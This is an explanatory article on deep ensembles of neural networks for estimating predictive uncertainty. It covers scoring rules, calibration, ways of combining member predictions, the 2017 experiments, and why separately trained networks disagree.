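# Deep ensembles: estimating predictive uncertainty with independently trained neural networks, and choosing how many to train

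## Predictive distributions and how they are judged

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same architecture and training data, each trained separately from its own random starting weights. Averaging their outputs gives one prediction, and users treat the spread between the networks as a sign of how far to trust it. The main questions are how to combine the outputs into a probability distribution, why the method is a heuristic, and how many networks to train when each one needs a full training run. A heuristic is a procedure that people adopt because it works in tests, without a derivation showing that it computes the quantity they want. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the method its present form.

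A network's weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that it uses to compute an output. Training starts them at random values and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. Each network in an ensemble is called a member, and the ensemble size, M, is the number of members.

### What a network outputs

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to every possible answer for a given input. Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

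$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Given a photograph of a bus, a softmax classifier with three classes would output three probabilities that sum to one, even if none of the classes were "bus". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate how such probabilities can mislead with an image classifier that labelled one test picture "typewriter keyboard" with probability 83% and another "stone wall" with 88%, and was wrong both times.

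In regression the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. A network with a single output gives a best guess but no probabilities. Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994 that the network should output two numbers, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the answer. A mean of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 puts about 68% of the probability between 18 and 22. Because the variance depends on the input $x$, the error bars can be wider for some inputs than for others.

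### Scoring a distribution against outcomes

Nobody observes the true probabilities, only what happened, so evaluation has to compare distributions with outcomes over many test examples. The commonest score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Lower is better. A probability of 0.8 on the correct class costs 0.22; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. For a Gaussian forecast, the NLL of an observed value $y$ is

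$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

As the predicted standard deviation grows, one term rises and the other falls. If the mean misses by 2 degrees, the loss without its constant is 1.19 for a standard deviation of 2, 7.31 for an overconfident 0.5, and 2.32 for an underconfident 10. The loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the error.

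The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A forecast of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first class correct, scores $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$. This version ranges from 0 to 2, but *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that many authors now halve it, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of classes, which would turn 0.14 into 0.047. Brier scores from different papers can therefore be compared only once their conventions are known. Because the Brier score is bounded and the NLL is not, a few confident mistakes can dominate an average NLL while barely changing an average Brier score.

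Both are proper scoring rules: scores whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. They are in fact strictly proper, which, as *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) explains, means that no other report does equally well. Say the true chance of rain is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 has an expected NLL of 0.61, and reporting 0.9 has one of 0.76. Properness is easy to lose. If the forecaster simply earned the probability placed on whatever happened, honesty would earn $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ on average and a flat claim of certain rain would earn 0.70, so the rule would pay for exaggeration. The NLL escapes this because its expected value under true probabilities $q$ splits into two parts,

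$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where the entropy $H(q)$ is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no forecast can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is a penalty that is zero only if the forecast $p$ equals $q$.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Calculating it involves grouping predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. If half the predictions have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, the error is 5%. The result depends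 somewhat on how the bins are chosen.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. If a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, a classifier that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each animal for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish them. It lacks sharpness, the concentration of probability on few answers. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) cites as an advantage. The constant classifier has an NLL of 0.69, while one that assigns 0.9 to its chosen animal and is right nine times in ten has an NLL of 0.33.

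Softmax probabilities were often badly calibrated when deep ensembles appeared. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured calibration errors mostly between 4% and 10% across image and text classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an error of 16.53%, against 4.85% for a much older, less accurate five-layer network. They explain that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss, usually the NLL, by raising its confidence, and the extra confidence is not matched by accuracy on new examples. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL was getting worse. Training with a proper scoring rule therefore does not guarantee good probabilities on data outside the training set.

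Guo and colleagues' remedy was temperature scaling, which makes a classifier more or less confident by dividing its logits (or, equivalently, its log-probabilities) by one fitted number $T$ and then applying softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51. Accuracy doesn't change because the classes stay in the same order. They chose the $T$ that minimised NLL on held-out validation data, which reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

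Temperature scaling takes little computation, so ensembles should be expected to improve on a single network corrected this way. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling as a baseline because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences between models, and rescaling removes the differences in overall confidence. But the method applies the same $T$ to every input, so it cannot lower confidence specifically for unfamiliar ones. Guo and colleagues also assumed that validation and test data came from the same source. These limitations matter most for out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source than the training data.

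### Noise in the outcome and ignorance of the model

A predicted probability of one half can come from randomness in the outcome or from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. Uncertainty from noise in the outcome, which more data of the same kind would not remove, is called aleatoric. Uncertainty from not knowing the right model, which more data could reduce, is called epistemic. The distinction matters in practice because epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect data or hand the case to a person, while aleatoric uncertainty has to be accepted.

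The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the chosen model and features. Suppose two varieties of apple are sorted by weight alone, and their weights overlap. Within the overlap, weighing more apples will not settle the variety, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If colour is added as a second feature, the varieties may separate completely, leaving only uncertainty about where the boundary runs. That uncertainty is epistemic, and there may be more of it than before, since a model with more features needs more data to fit. Even a coin toss can be classified differently if more is known about the coin. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy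 deep learning*, accordingly call the split a modelling convention.

Enlarging the training set may not reduce all epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden yes-or-no fact fully determines the outcome, but no amount of ordinary training data carries information about that fact. A single observation of another kind would reveal it, so the uncertainty is not aleatoric in the usual sense. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the kind that more data can reduce, "more data" has to include kinds of data that the training set does not contain.

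### Averaging over every possible set of weights

Bayesian statistics has a standard treatment of ignorance about the model. Before seeing data, one states a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the network's weights $w$. Bayes' rule then combines it with the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

Here $p(D \mid w)$, the likelihood, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training data. The result $p(w \mid D)$ is the posterior, the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the data. To predict the answer $y$ for a new input $x$, one takes the prediction of every possible set of weights and averages them in proportion to their posterior probability:

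$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This integral is the Bayesian model average. For example, if there are only two candidate settings, equally probable beforehand, and the data are three times as likely under the first as under the second, the posterior weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5, the averaged probability is 0.8.

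Averaging predictions merges the two kinds of uncertainty, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman show with coins. The probability of heads is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias is equally probable. The forecasts differ only once there is evidence. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is still one half for the fair coin but has risen to 11/12 for the unknown one. To recover this difference from a set of models, one has to look at their individual predictions before averaging, which is why disagreement, the spread of the members' predictions on one input, is of interest.

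Neither integral can be computed exactly for a real network. Simple linear models allow exact formulas, but a network's output depends on its weights in such a complicated way that no closed form exists in general (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). Brute force is also infeasible, because trying just ten values for each of a million weights would mean evaluating $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ networks.

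Researchers therefore use approximations. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it to be as close to the posterior as its form allows. Monte Carlo sampling usually uses a Markov chain, which moves randomly through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The method averages the predictions made along the way. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, runs one trained network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and averages the results. All of these methods lose accuracy or require more computation. Gillis and Trappenberg report that when researchers used very computationally intensive sampling runs as a reference, the approximations that needed less computation often differed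 from it substantially. A deep ensemble also averages over several sets of weights, but they come from ordinary training runs rather than samples from the posterior, so researchers disagree about whether the method is Bayesian.

### From committees to deep ensembles

Network ensembles began as a way to make fewer mistakes. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed combining similar networks to reduce the error that remained after careful tuning. If three classifiers each err independently on 10% of inputs, a majority vote errs on only 2.8%. Networks trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

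In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed making committee members differ by training each on its own bootstrap sample, then averaging their predictions or taking a vote. A bootstrap sample is a dataset of the original size, drawn at random with replacement from the original examples, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Breiman named the procedure "bootstrap aggregating", or bagging, and argued in *Bagging Predictors* that it helps when small changes in the data cause large changes in the fitted predictor.

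The same resampling could also measure uncertainty. Paass (1992), in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, applied it to networks to estimate the predictive distribution for unseen inputs. A few years later Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, trained 25 small networks on bootstrap samples of 50 data points and added the variance between their outputs to an estimate of the noise. Intervals meant to contain 68% of new points contained 65%, against 58% for a simpler method. Most of that improvement came from estimating the noise on examples that a network had not trained on. The spread between networks was useful beyond the range of the training data, where it made the intervals steadily wider, while those of the simpler method stayed about the same. Heskes suggested treating a wide interval as a warning that a prediction was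 unreliable, and noted the drawback that the method needed some 20 to 50 trained networks.

In a 2017 conference paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues revived the idea for deep networks and replaced resampling with different random starting weights. They believed they were the first to both study such ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates and compare them with approximate Bayesian methods. Paass and Heskes had already drawn uncertainty estimates from networks trained on resampled data, so the work was new mainly in that comparison and in its scale, which extended to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

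## How a deep ensemble is trained and how its outputs are combined

Training a deep ensemble takes little more code than training one network. The 2017 method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues uses a proper scoring rule as the loss and trains five networks by default (M = 5).

### Training the members

Classifiers need no new loss, because their usual one, softmax cross-entropy, is the NLL under another name.

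Regression networks usually minimise squared error, which does not include a predicted variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead use the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), and each member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, as in Nix and Weigend. The variance output passes through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, which is always positive. They also add a small minimum variance, such as $10^{-6}$, for numerical stability. Without this minimum, a network that fitted one training point exactly could lower its loss without limit by shrinking the variance there towards zero.

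The program then draws M sets of starting weights and trains each network on the whole training set, in small batches taken in random order. The networks never interact, so M machines can train them at the same time. This is an advantage over boosting, an older family of ensemble methods that fits its members one after another. Members of a deep ensemble differ only in their starting weights and the order of their data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that these differences were enough in practice, and that training on bootstrap samples made their results worse.

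In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) used the same procedure on a larger scale. They trained 100 copies of an 18-layer network to predict El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. The copies differed only in the random seeds for their weights and batch order. The loss was the NLL plus a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting.

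The original recipe has one more step, which is optional. For every training example $x$ with answer $y$, the program constructs a slightly altered copy that the network finds harder:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(w_m, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $w_m$ are the weights of member $m$. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows, for each input value, whether raising it would raise the loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction. With $\epsilon$ at the recommended 1% of the input range, each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255 moves up or down by 2.55. Training then minimises the sum of the network's losses on $x$ and $x'$. This procedure, called adversarial training, is meant to make the predictive distribution change smoothly around the training points.

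The benefits of adversarial training varied by dataset. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, it improved results at every ensemble size and did better than changing the inputs in a random direction. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the effect shrank as members were added. It brought no significant gain in regression, and on data about naval propulsion plants it raised a single network's NLL from −5.65 to −4.08. (The NLL of a continuous outcome can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.) A conference reviewer considered adversarial training the weakest part of the paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg omits it from its description of the method.

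### Why a regression member needs a variance output

A common shortcut is to train several networks on squared error and use the variance between their predictions as the uncertainty. That variance measures only how much the networks' estimates of the mean outcome differ. With plenty of data, these estimates may nearly coincide, but the outcomes still scatter just as widely around the mean. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, an interval calculated from the predictions' variance and meant to contain 80% of outcomes extends only 0.13 to either side of the mean and contains about 10% of outcomes.

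Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found an error of this kind on a dataset for predicting songs' release years. The 80% intervals from five networks trained with squared error contained only 20% of the test outcomes. If the prediction errors were roughly Gaussian, the standard deviations were about a fifth as large as they should have been. Networks that output a variance were well calibrated on the same data.

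Training networks on squared error, without a variance output, can make the NLL much worse. On the Boston housing data, the NLL was 17.28 for five squared-error networks and 10.61 for ten, compared with 2.55 for one network with a variance output and 2.41 for five. On the power plant data, five networks had an NLL of 35.78 without the variance output and 2.79 with it. The naval propulsion data were an exception, where five squared-error networks did about as well as five with a variance output (−5.68 against −5.63).

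An ensemble is still useful when each network learns a variance. In a small demonstration, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew 20 points from the curve $y = x^3$ and added noise with a standard deviation of 3. Learning the variance improved a single network's error bars, and averaging five networks improved them further, especially away from the training points. The networks' means can differ in those regions, where a variance output has no data to learn from.

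### Combining Gaussian predictions

The ensemble's predictive distribution is an equally weighted mixture of the members' distributions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x) + p_2(y \mid x) + \dots + p_M(y \mid x)}{M}$$

Drawing from the mixture means picking one member at random and then drawing an answer from that member's distribution. If every member outputs a Gaussian, the mixture has mean and variance

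$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\sigma_m^2(x) + \mu_m^2(x)\big) - \mu_*^2(x)$$

The variance is easier to interpret after a rearrangement:

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

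Suppose five members predict means of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, each with variance 1. The mixture's mean is 11. The members' means differ from it by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so their variance is $(4+1+0+1+4)/5 = 2$. Adding the average member variance of 1 gives a total variance of 3. The ensemble's standard deviation is about 1.73, compared with 1 for each member. Gillis and Trappenberg call the average variance aleatoric and the variance of the means epistemic, but later research has questioned these names.

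A mixture of Gaussians is generally not Gaussian, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance to make quantiles and probabilities easier to compute. The approximation does little harm when the members' means are close together, but it can mislead when they are far apart. If two members predict 0 and 10, each with variance 1, the approximation has mean 5 and variance 26. Its density is highest at 5, where both members' densities are close to zero.

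### Combining class probabilities

For classifiers the mixture formula amounts to averaging the probability of each class. The entropy of the averaged distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, then splits in the same way as the variance does in regression:

$$H(p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, p)$$

The first term on the right is the members' average entropy. The second is the members' average divergence from their mean. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which measures how much better one could predict an answer drawn from the mixture after learning which member it came from.

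Two ensembles can have the same average prediction but different mutual information. For example, in one two-member ensemble, both members assign 50% to each of two classes. In another, one member assigns 99% and 1%, and the other assigns 1% and 99%. Both ensembles average to 50/50, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Each member of the first ensemble also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is 0. Each member of the second has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.64 nats.

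Mutual information is at most $\log M$ for an ensemble of $M$ members, which is 0.69 nats for two members and 1.61 for five, so values from ensembles of different sizes are not directly comparable when disagreement is strong. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement as the sum of the divergences, which is $M$ times the mutual information.

Variance can also measure disagreement between classifiers. McAfee and Barnes compute the variance of each class probability across the members and add these variances over the classes. On every input, this sum equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score improves on the average score of its members. For the confident pair above, each class contributes $0.49^2 = 0.24$, so the sum is 0.48. Whichever class is correct, one member scores almost 0 and the other 1.96, an average of 0.98, while the 50/50 averaged prediction scores 0.50, which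 is 0.48 lower. By this score, averaging therefore helps most where the members disagree most, and the gain can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

### The 2017 experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested regression on ten public datasets, using ensembles of five networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the two largest datasets). They repeated most tests on 20 random splits into training and test data. They compared the ensembles with previously published results for Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate Bayesian method. The table shows the comparison with dropout. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures only the error of the predicted mean, while the NLL depends on the whole predicted distribution. Lower is better for both.

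| Dataset | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 4.02 | 4.11 | 2.80 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
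| Wine | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Song year | 8.85 | 8.89 | 3.59 | 3.35 |

The ensembles had a lower NLL than probabilistic backpropagation on all ten datasets, and a lower NLL than dropout on eight. Several of the differences from dropout are too small to mean much. On the Boston data, for instance, the gap is 0.05 and both methods have a reported spread of 0.25. The gains are clearer on the energy, naval propulsion and yacht datasets.

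Dropout, however, had lower squared error on eight datasets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believed this was because their networks minimised the NLL and not the squared error. Their supplementary results mostly support this. Five networks trained on squared error had a lower RMSE than the standard ensemble on six datasets and the same RMSE on two, but a higher RMSE on the yacht and song data.

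Some of the ensemble's advantage over dropout in NLL came from the variance output and the training loss, so comparing ensembles only with dropout overstates the benefit of having several networks. On the energy data, dropout scored 1.99, a single network with a variance output scored 1.61, and five such networks scored 1.38. On the naval data, the single network scored −5.65, slightly better than the five.

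In their main classification test of unfamiliar inputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST digits, then tested them on further MNIST digits and on NotMNIST, a set of letter images of the same size. No digit is a correct label for a letter, so the best available prediction is close to uniform over the ten digits, with an entropy near $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats.

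On the digits, both the ensembles and dropout produced low entropy, as they should. On the letters, the ensembles' entropy rose much faster with M than dropout's did, and dropout still had a cluster of letters with entropy near zero, meaning it was almost completely confident in a wrong answer. The results were similar for networks trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals.

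A further test mixed digits with letters and counted only predictions whose confidence exceeded a threshold. Dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds because some letters passed them. The ensembles were much more robust, but they were not reliable on every letter. Their members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. Members can therefore agree because an input resembles the training data, even when their answer is wrong.

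The paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues appeared at the NeurIPS conference, which published three reviews of it. The reviewers saw little new in the method itself. One wrote that it combined well-known techniques and lacked the mathematical framework and guarantees of Bayesian models, but that, as far as the reviewer knew, nobody had yet applied those techniques to predictive uncertainty. Another judged it "not significantly novel, nor very sophisticated" but raised their score after discussion with the other reviewers.

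The most favourable reviewer objected that the paper did not discuss running time. The paper compared M trained networks with M dropout samples, although an extra dropout sample takes far less computation than an extra network. The reviewer also noted that, in the published graphs, ensembles still outperformed dropout when they had fewer networks than dropout had samples.

### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

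The mixture is not the only way to combine members. Many researchers average the logits and apply softmax once at the end. Each member's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant, which cancels in the softmax, so the result is a normalised geometric mean:

$$p_k \propto \Big(\prod_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}\Big)^{1/M}$$

Averaging probabilities and averaging logits differ most when one member nearly excludes a class. Suppose one member gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, and another gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Averaging the probabilities yields 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax yields 0.40, 0.56 and 0.04. With logits, a near-zero probability from one member can almost rule out fox, and the classes that neither member nearly excludes gain probability.

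Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, proved that whether an ensemble averages probabilities or logits, its NLL on every test example is no higher than the average NLL of its members. For probabilities, this follows because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Averaging logits gives each class the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, normalised so that the classes sum to 1. The logarithm of the geometric mean equals the average log-probability, and normalising can only raise the geometric means because they add up to at most 1 across the classes. The best member may still have a lower NLL than the ensemble.

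Both rules are cases of one formula, $\big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}^r\big)^{1/r}$, followed by normalisation. Setting $r = 1$ averages probabilities, and letting $r$ approach 0 averages logits. The guarantee holds only for values of $r$ from 0 to 1. When $r$ is very large, for example, the formula gives each class a value close to the highest probability that any member gave it. If two members give three classes 0.90, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90, 0.07, 0.03, those values are about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.07. After normalisation the first class has a probability of about 0.87, less than the 0.90 that both members gave it.

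The guarantee does not show which rule is better in practice. Razafindralambo and colleagues trained ensembles of ten on three tasks. The best $r$ was between 0.3 and 0.5 for skin-lesion images, between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews, and between 1.2 and 1.6 for CIFAR-100. Neither standard rule was best on all three tasks, and the best setting for CIFAR-100 was outside the guaranteed range. Averaging probabilities was less favourable on the skin-lesion data, which are strongly unbalanced, with about two thirds of the images in one class.

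This fits an earlier comparison, *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data* (Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham), which found no significant difference in accuracy or calibration between averaging logits and averaging probabilities on balanced datasets. When a few classes were common and many were rare, averaging logits helped if the training loss also corrected for the imbalance.

Averaging logits had a more consistent advantage in ensembles whose members receive different kinds of input. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports tests on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, with some networks trained on sound and others on images. At every ensemble size from 2 to 8, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy and averaging uncalibrated probabilities the lowest. Applying temperature scaling to each kind of network before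 averaging the probabilities closed part of the gap, which suggests that the gap is partly due to the sound and image networks differing in confidence. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble share an architecture and a dataset, so their confidence is less likely to differ in this way.

### Averaging quantiles

For numerical outcomes, researchers can also average the members' quantiles. The 90% quantile of a forecast is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. The ensemble's 90% quantile is the mean of the members' 90% quantiles, and every other quantile is computed the same way.

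For Gaussian members, averaging quantiles is the same as averaging their means and standard deviations. The five members in the earlier example, with means from 9 to 13 and variance 1, combine into a Gaussian with mean 11 and variance 1. Its 90% quantile is 12.3, compared with about 13.3 for the mixture, which has variance 3. The combined Gaussian does not include the members' disagreement about the mean, although a user can still calculate it separately.

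This can be an advantage, because the mixture has a known defect. If the members are individually calibrated and their forecasts differ, the mixture is too wide. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, set out to measure how much this matters. They used three kinds of network, which output a Gaussian-type distribution, a flexible quantile function or a histogram, and scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

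$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 \, dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the observed outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, and lower values are better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on a single value, it equals the absolute error.

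In one simulation, the outcomes had Gaussian noise and the Gaussian networks were already well calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap between the average member and the best possible forecast, while probability averaging closed at most 2.5%. In another simulation, the noise was skewed, which a Gaussian network could not represent. Probability averaging worked better for those networks, even though it gave the widest forecasts. On real forecasts of wind gusts over Germany, quantile averaging was better for all three kinds of network. Schulz and Lerch concluded that quantile averaging was often better for deep ensembles. They also advised improving the individual members first, since combining them could not correct serious systematic errors.

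The published version of this work, *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026), made the recommendation more conditional. It extended the comparison to twelve datasets and seven ways of producing an ensemble, including random starting weights, bagging and dropout. The two rules now won about equally often for the Gaussian and quantile networks, but quantile averaging won about three times in four for the histogram networks, whose forecasts were more often too wide before they were combined.

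Much of the difference came from the members' calibration. Probability averaging did best when the members were overconfident, because it widened the predictive distribution, while quantile averaging did best when they were calibrated or underconfident. On the small Boston dataset, bagged Gaussian networks were strongly overconfident. Probability averaging made their combined predictions calibrated, but quantile averaging corrected the overconfidence only slightly. Quantile averaging did better more often on the larger datasets. Its advantage was also greater when all the predictions came from a single trained network, as with dropout, than when the members were trained separately.

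Schulz and colleagues classify the original regression rule of deep ensembles as a form of quantile averaging. But in the five-member example, that rule gives a variance of 3, the same as the mixture, so it should widen the forecasts of calibrated members much as the mixture does.

Validation data can be used to choose between the rules. If clearly fewer than 90% of the outcomes fall within the members' 90% intervals, the results favour averaging probabilities. Otherwise they favour averaging quantiles. Schulz and colleagues also tried adjusting the averaged quantiles with a fitted shift and scale, which improved on plain quantile averaging in many cases, mainly on larger datasets. On the Boston data, where the validation sets held only about 91 examples, the adjustment narrowed forecasts that were already overconfident, possibly because it had overfitted.

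## Why networks started from different random weights disagree

The members of a deep ensemble learn from the same examples with the same loss, so their disagreement must come from random choices during training. These choices can matter because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well.

### Many solutions to one training problem

The loss landscape is the training loss pictured as a height above the space of all possible weights. Training moves downhill from a random point and ends near a minimum, where no small step lowers the loss further. A minimum's basin is the set of starting points from which training leads to it. A linear classifier with the usual loss has a bowl-shaped landscape, so every starting point leads to the same lowest loss. A deep network's landscape has a vast number of minima, and different starting points usually lead to different ones.

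Two solutions with the same training loss can make different predictions on new inputs. The curves $y = x$ and $y = x^3$ both pass through the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a training set of those three points gives no reason to prefer either. At $x = 2$, they predict 2 and 8.

Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 50 units has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ possible orderings. Members of an ensemble made of reordered copies would all make the same predictions, even though their weights were very different.

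This symmetry complicates the usual test for whether two networks share a basin. Researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss or accuracy along the way. They treat the networks as sharing a basin if performance stays good, and they call a drop in performance a barrier. But a barrier can separate two copies of the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, which always equals $x$. Swapping the units leaves the function unchanged, but halfway between the two settings every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. Finding out whether two networks disagree therefore requires comparing their predictions.

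### Predictions within one run and between runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) made this comparison in *Deep Ensembles* to explain why random starting weights worked so well. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For pairs of networks, they measured the angle between the weight vectors and the fraction of test images that the two networks labelled differently.

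Fort and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved during training. Checkpoints from the same run had largely similar weights and predictions. Networks from different runs had weight vectors almost at right angles, and their predictions differed far more. When Fort and colleagues plotted the predictions of many checkpoints in two dimensions, each run formed a separate group.

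They then tried to get varied predictions from a single trained network by applying dropout, moving the weights in random directions, and drawing new weights from two Gaussian distributions fitted to the weights from the last stage of training. One Gaussian treated each weight independently, and the other followed the few directions in which the weights had varied most. The sampled weights could lie quite far from the original ones, but the predictions stayed close to those of the original network.

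Disagreement alone would be a poor measure of success, because damaging a network's weights also changes its predictions. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the sampled network's error rate and compared methods at similar accuracy. Independent runs combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four sampling methods. The gap was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

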